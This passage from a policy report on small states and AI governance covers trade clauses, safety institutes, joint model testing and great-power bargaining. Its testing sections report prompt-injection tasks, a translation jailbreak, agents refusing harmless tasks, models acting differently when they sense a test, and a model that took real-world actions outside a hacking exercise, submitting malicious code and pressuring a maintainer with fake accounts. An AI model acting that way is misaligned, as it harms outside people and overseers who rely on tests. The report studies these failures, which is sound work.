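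The network suits the threat from AI fairly well, though it was not designed for it. If AI mostly makes familiar attacks faster, an island with two security staff gains more from a quick warning and outside help than from an AI law it lacks the staff to enforce. The weakness is that the money and expertise come largely from Australia, so the islands have replaced some of their dependence on technology companies with dependence on a friendly government.

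### AI clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements give small states another way to make rules about AI. The best-known example is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June 2020 and South Korea joined in 2024. Under Article 8.2, on AI, the members "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible use. They must also try to take account of recognised principles such as transparency and fairness.

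This only requires members to try, so it is hard to violate. A government could probably comply by publishing a short set of voluntary guidelines. The agreement's procedure for settling disputes covers the AI article, but members excluded the rules on moving data across borders, which are the most commercially important clauses.

Other clauses place firmer limits on governments. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, generally stops a government from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale. This protects companies against copying, but critics fear that such clauses could hinder regulators inspecting AI systems. Some later agreements therefore make exceptions for investigations. So far, trade negotiators have been more willing to restrict what governments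 may demand of software companies than to impose requirements on the companies.

The newest group of this kind has done little on AI. Fourteen small and medium-sized economies, including Singapore, Switzerland, Rwanda, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates, launched the Future of Investment and Trade Partnership in September 2025. Its founding priorities were supply chains, investment, trade barriers other than tariffs, and technology that makes trade easier, such as electronic trade documents. They did not include AI safety or access to models. The group would suit a discussion of access because its members include both rich and poor states, all of which rely on foreign frontier AI.

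### Could a treaty guarantee access?

No trade agreement appears to promise a country continued access to foreign AI services. Existing rules were written mainly to stop governments from blocking imports, and they protect a buyer much less when the supplier's government blocks the sale. The table applies four of these rules to a customer in Singapore who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

| Rule | What it does | Would it have helped? |
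|---|---|---|
| Ban on customs duties on digital transmissions, in DEFA | Stops the buyer's government from taxing digital imports | No. Washington cut off the supply and did not tax it |
| Services rules in the US–Singapore free trade agreement | Protect each country's service suppliers in the other's market | Very little. The Singaporean was a customer, not a supplier |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) limits on export bans | Restrict bans on exporting goods | Probably not. A hosted model is a service, though a chip is a good |
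| DEPA's AI article | Asks members to promote responsible AI | No. The United States is not a member |

Wired-Gov describes the first of these as a notable part of DEFA. It keeps AI subscriptions cheaper, but it deals with a different danger.

A new treaty could include an explicit promise not to cut off AI services, but it would almost certainly also have a security exception. The exception in the US–Singapore agreement lets each government take any measure "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and DEPA has nearly the same wording. Under such a clause, Washington could have sent the June letter and told Singapore that it considered the order necessary, which would have left an arbitrator little to decide.

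WTO panels have been less deferential. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine held that it could check whether a government claiming the WTO's security exception really faced an emergency in international relations. In 2022 another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to a body that has had too few judges to hear appeals since 2019, so the ruling has no legal force. When China complained about American chip controls later that year, the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security.

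A security exception would therefore defeat a promise of access in the case that small states fear most. The promise might still stop a government from favouring its own customers for commercial reasons. It might also require the government to give users, such as a hospital that runs on a hosted model, a few weeks' notice so they can move to another model. But a government that believes a model is dangerous will not want to leave it running for those weeks, so the right to notice would probably need an exception too.

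In October 2025 Singapore and New Zealand announced that they had largely agreed a pact to keep essential goods such as food and fuel moving between them in a crisis. Each country has something the other needs. A similar pact on AI would need the United States or China as a member, and no small state can offer either of them anything as hard to replace as a frontier model. Dependent states could more realistically promise one another time on their own computers to run open-weight models when a foreign service fails.

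### Loose terms and varied members

The visible results of this cooperation are shared texts and some common positions. ASEAN's guide gave its members a template, and the 2024 Digital FOSS meeting agreed on what small states wanted from a UN negotiation. An official quoted in GovInsider's *ASEAN member states come to agreement on DEFA* expects the treaty to give the region a clearer collective voice on digital trade. Enforcement is rare outside the EU. There is little evidence that any of the voluntary texts has reduced misuse, and nobody seems to have tried to measure their effect.

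Mohamed Shareef, the former Maldivian minister, sees the same pattern in South Asia. In *South Asia's smallest states taught the biggest lessons in AI this year* (2026), he argues that ten months after the New Delhi summit, the region had issued more statements than it had built institutions. Each government still had to set up and fund its own regulators.

Defenders of these groups reply that voluntary terms hold such varied members together. This is largely true of ASEAN, whose members include wealthy Singapore, one-party Vietnam and Laos, and Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. They would struggle to agree on a regulator with the power to demand company records, and some would use that power against their critics. Even with its flexible terms, DEFA took three years to negotiate, and CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026) reports that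 Gan said it reflected how unevenly prepared the members were. Only four or five members might have signed a stricter agreement.

The EU could agree on binding AI rules because its members already had a common market, a court and decades of practice in accepting the results of joint votes. Estonia, as an EU member, did not have to build these institutions for AI. Members of the Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS) share no such institutions and have no obvious reason to create them for one technology.

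Loose terms can also become stricter. ASEAN started with a voluntary guide in 2024 and had a treaty with AI provisions by the end of 2026. The case for loose terms is weakest where one member's neglect harms the rest, because a voluntary agreement keeps that member in the agreement without changing its behaviour. In such cases, the more willing members could act within their own borders, as European countries did when they inspected foreign ships in their ports. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, can't close a scam compound in Cambodia, but they can agree to delay suspicious payments to the banks that serve it.

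## How do small states take part in testing models and setting safety research priorities?

Governments that cannot make a foreign developer hand over its records can still test its models, and several have set up AI safety institutes to do this. Institute staff write tasks, run a model on them many times, score the results and report their findings to the developer, their own government or the public. They also study how to make these tests more reliable. Most institutes cannot block a release, so they need developers to cooperate and act on the results.

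How much the testers learn depends on which version of the model they get.

| Access | What the testers get | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | The model as customers get it, after release | How well the safeguards hold in ordinary use |
| Early access | A version from before release | Problems the developer can still fix before launch |
| Reduced safeguards | A version with filters or refusals switched off | The full extent of a dangerous ability |
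| Weights | The model itself, on the testers' own machines | How it behaves after alteration, and how it works inside |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model decides what access testers get, and may grant several kinds. Ideally, an institute tests a model both through an ordinary account, which mostly measures how well the filters work, and without the filters, which shows what the model could do if they failed.

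### Singapore's institute and the international network

In 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI Safety Institute. The centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million. Spread over five years, that would be about £6 million a year, while Britain's AISI has had about £66 million a year. The comparison is rough because the centre also works on other subjects, such as privacy technology.

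The institute belongs to an international network that ten members founded in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Singapore is the only member with fewer than 10 million people. Estonia takes part only through the EU's AI Office, and Switzerland and Rwanda are not members. Kenya is large but fairly poor, so its experience may be a better guide for Rwanda than Singapore's.

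The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. The network had always worked on test methods, so its new name was partly a change of emphasis, but it also suited Washington. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute (CAISI), wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

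The network still had ten members when it presented its first guide to good practice at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends that they define what they want to measure, choose tests that fit, and check automatic scores against human judgement on a sample. It does not cover testing safeguards, agents or how likely a model is to misbehave, so it offers little direct help with misuse. The members plan to work on agents next.

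### Three rounds of joint testing

Singapore helped to lead all three of the network's published joint exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model |
| Languages | 14 in the language test | 10 | 9 |
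| Tasks | Three existing benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language on crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to get round safeguards | 156 tasks per language in which an agent might commit fraud or leak data |

The last two columns leave out separate work on cybersecurity, which Britain led.

In the first exercise, a pilot, the American institute ran the language test. Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The questions were multiple choice, so nobody had to judge free-text answers. The three institutes learned that small differences in how they set up the same test could change the scores, which is a problem for any government that wants to rely on another's results.

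In the second exercise, the models wrote full answers. A third model labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language then checked the labels. If they disagreed with the third model, their label counted. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The paper does not identify which model received which score.

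The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. For example, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The judge accepted an answer that mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need, while the human reviewer did not accept it.

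The third exercise tested agents that had simulated tools, such as a payment system or an email account. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The institutes also changed their method by using two judge models, keeping the judges' verdicts off the sheet that human reviewers filled in, and scoring all of the agent's actions as well as the final result.

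*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. These rates are far lower than in the second exercise, but not every failure was dangerous. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to use the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks failed in one of these ways. It is therefore hard to separate poor safeguards from incompetence in the totals.

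The automatic judges also did worse than before. They disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of the 156 tasks, or about 23 to 64 labels per model, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient, so an institute that relied on automatic scoring alone would have overestimated the agents' safety.

### Safeguards in other languages

A weak safeguard in one language is a danger everywhere, because an attacker can use translation software. In 2023 researchers at Brown University bypassed GPT-4's safeguards on 79% of a set of harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Developers have little commercial reason to test thoroughly in a language with a million speakers. Small states are well placed to contribute this testing because it requires people who know the language and the country more than it requires computing power.

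Testers need local knowledge because a literal translation can spoil a test. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese in the second exercise, found that translation software kept switching to Mandarin. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a model had no infringement to refuse there.

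Testing models in one language is a manageable amount of work. If translating a prompt takes five minutes and checking an answer takes three, testing two models on 699 prompts takes about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks of one person's time. A careful test would need a second reviewer, because people disagree about borderline answers. Agents are harder to test, because translators have to make the same name changes in the task and in the tools' code, or the tools stop working.

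The models were not always safer in English than in other languages. In the second exercise, scores in every other language were within about 10 to 15% of the English score. Safeguards were weakest against prompts designed to get round them, and at least one model gave acceptable answers to such prompts only about half the time in Korean, Kiswahili and Japanese, which is not a neglected language. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages. In the third exercise, the larger model was safest in English, but the smaller one was not. With so few tasks, chance could move a model's score in one language by about eight percentage points.

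In late 2024, Singapore also organised a red-teaming challenge, in which participants deliberately tried to make models misbehave. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls it the first such exercise to cover several languages and cultures. It focused on the Asia-Pacific region, and participants got past the safeguards more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

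However, every language in the joint exercises has tens of millions of speakers. Nobody tested Estonian or Kinyarwanda. Rwanda may benefit from Kenya's work, since Kiswahili is one of its official languages, but the results cannot show how a model behaves in Estonian.

Doing the language work also does not give a country control of the test. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that Singapore and Britain ran models in each, while Kenya and Canada ran none. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The reports may leave out some of Kenya's work, and Kenya may have preferred this division of labour. Even so, Adan and colleagues make a good case that each participant should get its own access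 to the models and lead one part of the exercise, since Kenya otherwise has no evident way to repeat the test on next year's models.

### Setting research priorities

Singapore has also tried to influence what researchers study. On 26 April 2025 it hosted a one-day conference on AI safety for more than 100 people from 11 countries. They came from American and Chinese universities, safety institutes and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University had drafted a list of research problems. The organisers revised it using the participants' comments and published it on 8 May as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

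The Consensus divides the research into three groups:

- risk assessment: measuring what a model can do and how much harm it could cause, including through outside audits
- development: specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking the result
- control: monitoring a system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong

The groups are meant to work as successive defences. If a test misses a dangerous ability, good design may keep the model from using it, and if that fails too, someone monitoring the model may be able to stop it. The Consensus also argues that rival developers and countries can share some of this research without giving up an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

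The Singapore Consensus is a list of research topics without funding or deadlines, and it left out contested questions about regulation, which helps explain why Chinese and American researchers could both support it. Singapore AISI calls it a "living document" that remains open to comment. In January 2026 Singapore announced more than S$1 billion for AI research up to 2030, with responsible AI among the priorities, but it had already been funding such work before the conference.

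The Consensus builds on the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments agreed to at Bletchley Park. Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, leads the more than 100 experts who work on the report, and Britain's AISI provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second, which the United States did not back, in February 2026. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, and Ireland, New Zealand, Rwanda, Singapore and Switzerland did so for the first edition. The nominees can comment on drafts but cannot insist on changes, because the writers decide what to say.

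The 2026 edition warned that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, and that good results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. Britain's AISI encountered a version of this problem a few months later.

### What testing without safeguards revealed

In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The institute had switched on internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 attempts. Those nine attempts account for most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI recorded. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos,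 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports 122 attempts across all models, so only one of the other models' 79 attempts involved such actions.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

The institute then recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real person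 with no connection to the test did not make attacks less frequent. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

A year earlier, in the network's third exercise, reviewers had noticed at least seven English tasks in which an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated. In one task, the agent invented a false identity and used it to file an official application, while advising the user to run such simulations responsibly. The reviewers blamed much of this on unrealistic tools. Järviniemi and colleagues now recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is fake.

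An institute with an ordinary customer account would probably have learned none of this, because the filters would have stopped the hacking. AISI needed a version of the model without filters, many long runs, and records of the model's reasoning. It also needed secure test systems. Its systems failed, and it has since rebuilt them and no longer gives models internet access by default. Developers have reason to hesitate before giving the same version to an institute with ten staff, when even AISI, one of the world's best-funded institutes, let a model attack strangers.

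### Can a small institute get the same access?

Singapore is trying to work more closely with AI developers. In June 2026 it agreed with Microsoft to explore ways of testing frontier models and to exchange good practice (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). On 14 October it signed a memorandum with Anthropic, which promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). The memorandum also covers incident response (CNA, 2026, *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*). These exchanges could lead to early access to models, but they do not give Singapore a right to it.

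Britain's experience suggests that such access is fragile. In September, Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time, releasing Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). A month later, The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI and had now dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain is a close US ally and has far more testers than any small state. If Washington can interrupt Britain's access with a request, Singapore cannot count on keeping whatever access Anthropic gives it.

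Most small states will have to rely on other people's reports about frontier models, so they need to know how far to trust those reports. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for outside evaluators to control what they publish, disclose what access they had, and take no payment that depends on their findings. An official in Rwanda could check a report against these points without running a model.

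Independent work on a smaller scale is still possible. The Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI designed and ran its own study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, using about 20 hours of grant-funded processor time. Adan and colleagues rate the study among the most independent of the twelve African projects they examined. But none of the twelve projects had access to a closed model before its release, so any evidence they produced on such models came too late to affect a launch.

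### Sharing the work or repeating it

When small institutes share the work of testing, each can do what the others cannot. If ten of them each ran the same English hacking benchmark on the same model, they would mostly waste money. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that institutes can also publish joint results quickly.

Some repetition is still worth paying for. If everyone uses the same judge model and scoring guide, any flaws in them affect everyone's results. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. In the third, France ran its own version with another judge prompt, and Korea tried models of different sizes. Checks like these cost much less than a second full exercise.

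Shared tests also become less reliable over time. The institutes published the prompts from the second exercise so that others could use them, but developers may then train on them, deliberately or not, which would inflate later scores. The network's guide recommends keeping some questions or answers private. A group of small states could share their methods openly but keep a set of prompts in their own languages private. ASEAN's new safety network could do this for Malay, Thai and Lao.

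France's institute advises evaluators with little money to start with the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. If Estonia's health ministry has to decide whether to buy a particular chatbot, a few hundred well-chosen questions in Estonian would be more useful than repeating a hacking benchmark that Britain has already completed.

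## How do small states position themselves between the great powers, and do they have influence?

Joint testing makes a small state useful to larger ones and may give it some influence over them, though political scientists mostly expect that influence to be modest. Robert Keohane's *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) defines a small power as one whose leaders believe it can never make a significant difference to world affairs, alone or in a small group. Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) explains how seven small European democracies prospered by adapting quickly to markets that others shaped. They depended too much on trade to shut out foreign goods and lacked the resources to remake their industries. Thorhallsson and Steinsson argue in *The Theory of Shelter* (2018) that small states also seek shelter from a larger state or an organisation, which can make a crisis less likely,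 help during one and support the recovery, but may set conditions in return. If these theories apply to AI, a small state will adopt foreign models quickly, attach itself to a supplier or a bloc, and rarely change what developers build.

Long (2017) is more hopeful, arguing in *Small States, Great Power?* that a small state can draw power from its own assets (such as a strategic location), a close relationship with a great power, or joint action with other states. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Estonia and Rwanda have each relied on a different mix of these.

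### Singapore and the sale of Manus

Singapore works with both great powers and tries not to join either side. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes the results: Google has committed more than $850 million to the country, Amazon's cloud business is investing another S$12 billion by 2028, and Huawei has had a cloud and AI laboratory there since 2019. Chan Chun Sing, the defence minister, said in September 2026 that Singapore "always chooses Singapore's side" and that staying relevant to both powers takes trust and credibility (Yeo, 2026, *Singapore ‘always chooses Singapore’s side’ amid US-China rivalry*).

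The sale of Manus showed that this position gives little protection to companies that move to Singapore. Manus is an AI agent from Butterfly Effect, a company that began in Beijing. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Chinese threat to Singapore* reports that the company raised $75 million in April 2025 in a round led by an American investor, which prompted the US Treasury to investigate. In July, the company moved its headquarters and 40 core staff to Singapore. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

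On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered the parties to cancel Meta's deal with Manus. The deal had already gone through, so Meta had to undo it. By June Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus said it would resume independent operations (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*, 2026).

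Beijing could enforce the order without Singapore's courts. Engelsberg Ideas reports that China's planning agency summoned the founders and that the authorities then barred them from leaving the country. A company can change its legal home in a few months, but its founders may still have families, property and colleagues in the country it left.

Singapore's government made no public comment for ten weeks. At a forum on 6 July, the national development minister said that China's intervention had not broken local law, and that a company's home government decides whether it may leave. He also said he respected the security concerns of both powers (China Economic Review, *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal*, 2026). At the same forum, he proposed working more closely with China on AI (Tham, *S’pore, China can deepen collaboration, develop solutions that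 benefit the world*, 2026).

Singapore kept its good relations with Beijing, but it now has somewhat less to offer companies. A Chinese founder who moves there to reach American investors now knows that Beijing may reverse a sale and that Singapore will probably not object. Engelsberg Ideas predicts that other Chinese start-ups will reconsider the move. That is plausible, though the essay gives no figures on companies that changed their plans. In November 2026 Washington added Singapore to the places that need a US licence for advanced chips. Both powers have acted against businesses in Singapore despite its good relations with them.

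### Chips for the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates chose the United States as its main AI supplier. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In March 2025 the Emirati government promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Two months later the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to draw five gigawatts, about 30 times as much power as a single frontier training cluster. That November the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

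The country gained access to a large supply of advanced chips, along with a partnership with OpenAI that includes nationwide access to a chatbot. In return it gave up much of its freedom to work with Chinese suppliers, and it still has to ask Washington for each new generation of chips.

The partnership did not protect Emirati customers from a shutdown. On 3 June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that alignment "does not guarantee access to the most cutting-edge models in a crisis". Nine days later, the US directive on Anthropic's models made no exception for partners. The chips already in Abu Dhabi kept working, so the Emirates could still run open-weight models on a scale few other dependent states could match.

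### Estonia inside two blocs

Estonia finds shelter in the EU and NATO. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety* that on 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened its programme for cyber defenders to organisations including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A month earlier, Singapore's government had no such access, although its economy is far larger than Estonia's. Estonia could not have attracted the same attention alone, but it would have benefited only as far as ENISA and NATO shared what they found.

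The US directive ended that access ten days later. A bloc can negotiate with a company more effectively than its smallest members can, but the company still has to obey its own government.

Estonia also has to accept positions that other members shape, except on the few subjects where it leads, such as cyber defence. After a large cyberattack on the country in 2007, NATO accredited a cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Experts working with the centre wrote the *Tallinn Manual*, a widely used guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017) calls this kind of influence issue-specific power, which a state builds by concentrating its few diplomats and experts on the subjects that matter most to it.

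Membership leaves room for separate deals as well. In 2025 Estonia arranged directly with OpenAI for secondary-school pupils to use a version of ChatGPT.

### Rwanda's African coalition

Rwanda has no rich bloc to join, so it has tried to lead a bloc of poorer African states. In April 2025 it hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, where about 50 governments backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for computing, skills and new companies. President Kagame also chairs Smart Africa, a Kigali-based alliance of some 40 governments.

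This has made Rwanda more prominent than its size would suggest. AI companies send people to its meetings, and Anthropic signed a memorandum with its government in February 2026 on using AI in health and education. But the declaration did not require anyone to pay into the fund. Rwanda needs outside money for most of what the coalition wants, and donors and companies can choose which parts to support.

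Rwanda's partners also have their own plans. Thorhallsson and Steinsson argue that small states rarely form natural coalitions because their interests differ too much, except on questions about size itself. The same applies to an African group that includes Nigeria and Kenya, which are far larger than Rwanda. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that those two countries are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers. If Rwanda and its neighbours copied one of those drafts, a developer would face the same rules across a much larger market. But the declaration's emphasis on investment suggests that most members have other priorities.

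Few small states can choose freely among these strategies. The Emirates' strategy depends on oil money and cheap energy, Estonia's on its place in Europe, and Singapore's on a reputation it spent decades building. Cabo Verde could join a coalition like Rwanda's right away, but it would gain less from this than from the other strategies because the coalition has so little to bargain with.

### South Korea, Singapore and India as "swing states"

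Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, presents a more optimistic theory. It concerns "technological swing states", which have technical skill and ties to both great powers but cannot impose rules on others. The argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, and companies and governments have reasons to keep what they do know secret.
2. Regulators therefore check procedures instead, through audits, certificates and incident reports.
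3. Washington and Beijing cannot reliably verify each other's AI abilities or promises, so a state that runs trusted checks can mediate between them.

Tran tests the theory on three countries by process tracing, which means examining a series of events for evidence of how one led to the next. Tran borrows terms from network theory but does no network calculations.

| State | Strategy | Main example |
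|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Delay commitments and keep options open | Won US waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China |
| Singapore | Work with each power on separate tasks | Wrote an AI governance framework that industry groups use as a template |
| India | Change what the debate is about | Used its 2023 chairmanship of the G20 to promote AI for development |

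Tran concludes that all three countries turned uncertainty into influence. The evidence is strongest for South Korea, because Washington changed how it applied its rules. But by Tran's figures, South Korea makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips, and its bargaining power probably comes more from its chip factories than from the difficulty of understanding AI. Tran also says that South Korea's favoured place in the abandoned 2025 US framework partly protected it from chip controls.

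Singapore is the only small state of the three. Its strengths are in software, data rules and standards, which Tran says make its partnerships easy to reverse. That helps Singapore avoid being trapped in them, but its partners can leave just as easily. The paper shows that others have used Singapore's standards, but gives no case of Washington or Beijing changing a policy because of them.

Tran also chose all three countries for their technical ability and included no similar state that tried to mediate and failed, so the study cannot show how often these strategies work. Tran acknowledges that three cases are only a first exploration and does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence.

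### Can outsiders steer AI development?

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that countries without frontier developers cannot steer what those developers build. He writes about middle powers, but most small states have even less to bargain with. His argument rests on four claims:

- The EU's AI Act is the strongest attempt so far, and it is faltering. If a rule becomes too burdensome, a developer can ask the US government for help.
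- The UN has no real power over an issue when a major power objects.
- Foreign technology rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention. Washington now watches closely and may retaliate.
- Trying anyway does harm, because American voters come to see AI safety as a foreign project, and governments at home distrust advisers who put a global mission before the national interest.

Leicht wants these countries to prepare for AI's effects instead. He argues that criminals will target rich populations whose governments are slow to respond, so defence against misuse should come first. A government that cannot regulate the models has to pay for defences, which may also help other countries. Singapore's orders to banks and power companies in spring 2026 fit this advice.

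Schwab and colleagues' survey partly supports him. Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law, and three quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. But weak laws may reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of power. Few of these governments have tried to bind a developer, so their record is little evidence of what would happen if they did.

Researchers disagree about how much the EU's AI rules benefit customers outside Europe. According to one argument that Schwab and colleagues review, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe, so customers elsewhere gain little. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that follows the code makes its product safer for everyone. This second argument is stronger for safeguards built in during training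 than for filters, because a separate model for each market would be expensive, while filters are easier to vary by country.

### Six kinds of leverage

Leicht's opponents think outsiders have more bargaining power than he believes, especially together. The boldest plan he discusses comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign against the development of superintelligence. By Leicht's account, a coalition of middle powers would demand limits on AI development and threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in the United States if Washington refused. He credits the two organisations with honesty about what achieving this would take, but calls the plan "an outright impossible sell". Each member could gain by leaving the coalition and making its own deal with Washington, and for a small state that deal might include the chips and models it originally wanted.

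Chatham House proposes a milder approach, in which countries negotiate with AI companies as a group. They would appeal to the interest they share with the companies in keeping customers' trust and preventing large-scale disruption. They would also strengthen the network of AI safety institutes to help in a crisis. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels of communication between rivals.

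How much either plan could achieve depends on what small states can offer or withhold.

| Leverage | Who has it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | EU members, through EU law | A single small state has few customers |
| Chip supply | A few states with specialised suppliers, such as Austria | Using it would damage their own industry |
| Data-centre sites | Singapore, Ireland, Norway | Companies can build elsewhere |
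| Votes | More than half of UN members | UN resolutions on AI do not bind developers |
| Neutrality | Singapore, Switzerland | It helps only when both rivals want to talk |
| Expertise | Estonia in cyber defence, Singapore in testing | Developers decide what outsiders may see |

A market of Singapore's size is easy to ignore. Based on Microsoft's usage rates for the second quarter of 2026, the country has a little under three million working-age users of generative AI, about 0.3% of the world total.

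Chip supply looks like a more promising source of influence because a few firms are very hard to replace. IMS Nanofabrication, near Vienna, makes machines that write the master patterns for the most advanced chips. If Austria stopped those exports, chipmakers would notice quickly. Leicht accepts that countries in the supply chain have real leverage but considers using it "economically suicidal". A threat to stop exports is credible only in an extreme emergency, because Austria would lose an important company's sales and probably the company's next investments, and as an EU member it could not easily run its own trade policy.

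Hosting a foreign company's data centre gives a state some bargaining power, but less than hosting a foreign company's mine. The economist Raymond Vernon observed in the 1970s that a foreign mining company has the stronger bargaining position until it builds its mine, after which the host government can demand better terms because the company can't move the mine. A data centre is also hard to move, and its host can tax it or limit its electricity. But its chips go out of date within a few years, and the host needs the supplier's cooperation to replace them.

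Expertise is the safest asset for a small state to build because it is useful even if it brings no influence. It can also determine whether a supplier trusts the state. Thorhallsson and Steinsson note that the United States denied Iceland access to intelligence early in the Cold War because Iceland could not store secrets safely. A developer may refuse a small state access to a dangerous model for the same reason, and better security would remove that objection.

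How much a small state asks for matters as much as its leverage. Leicht is probably right that none of these assets could make Washington accept foreign limits on what US companies develop. But early warnings, incident reports and access for a few cyber defenders are much smaller concessions for a supplier, and developers have already granted some of them, as the EU's talks with Anthropic showed. Small states can therefore follow Leicht's advice on defence and still bargain for better terms.

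### A frontier model with many owners

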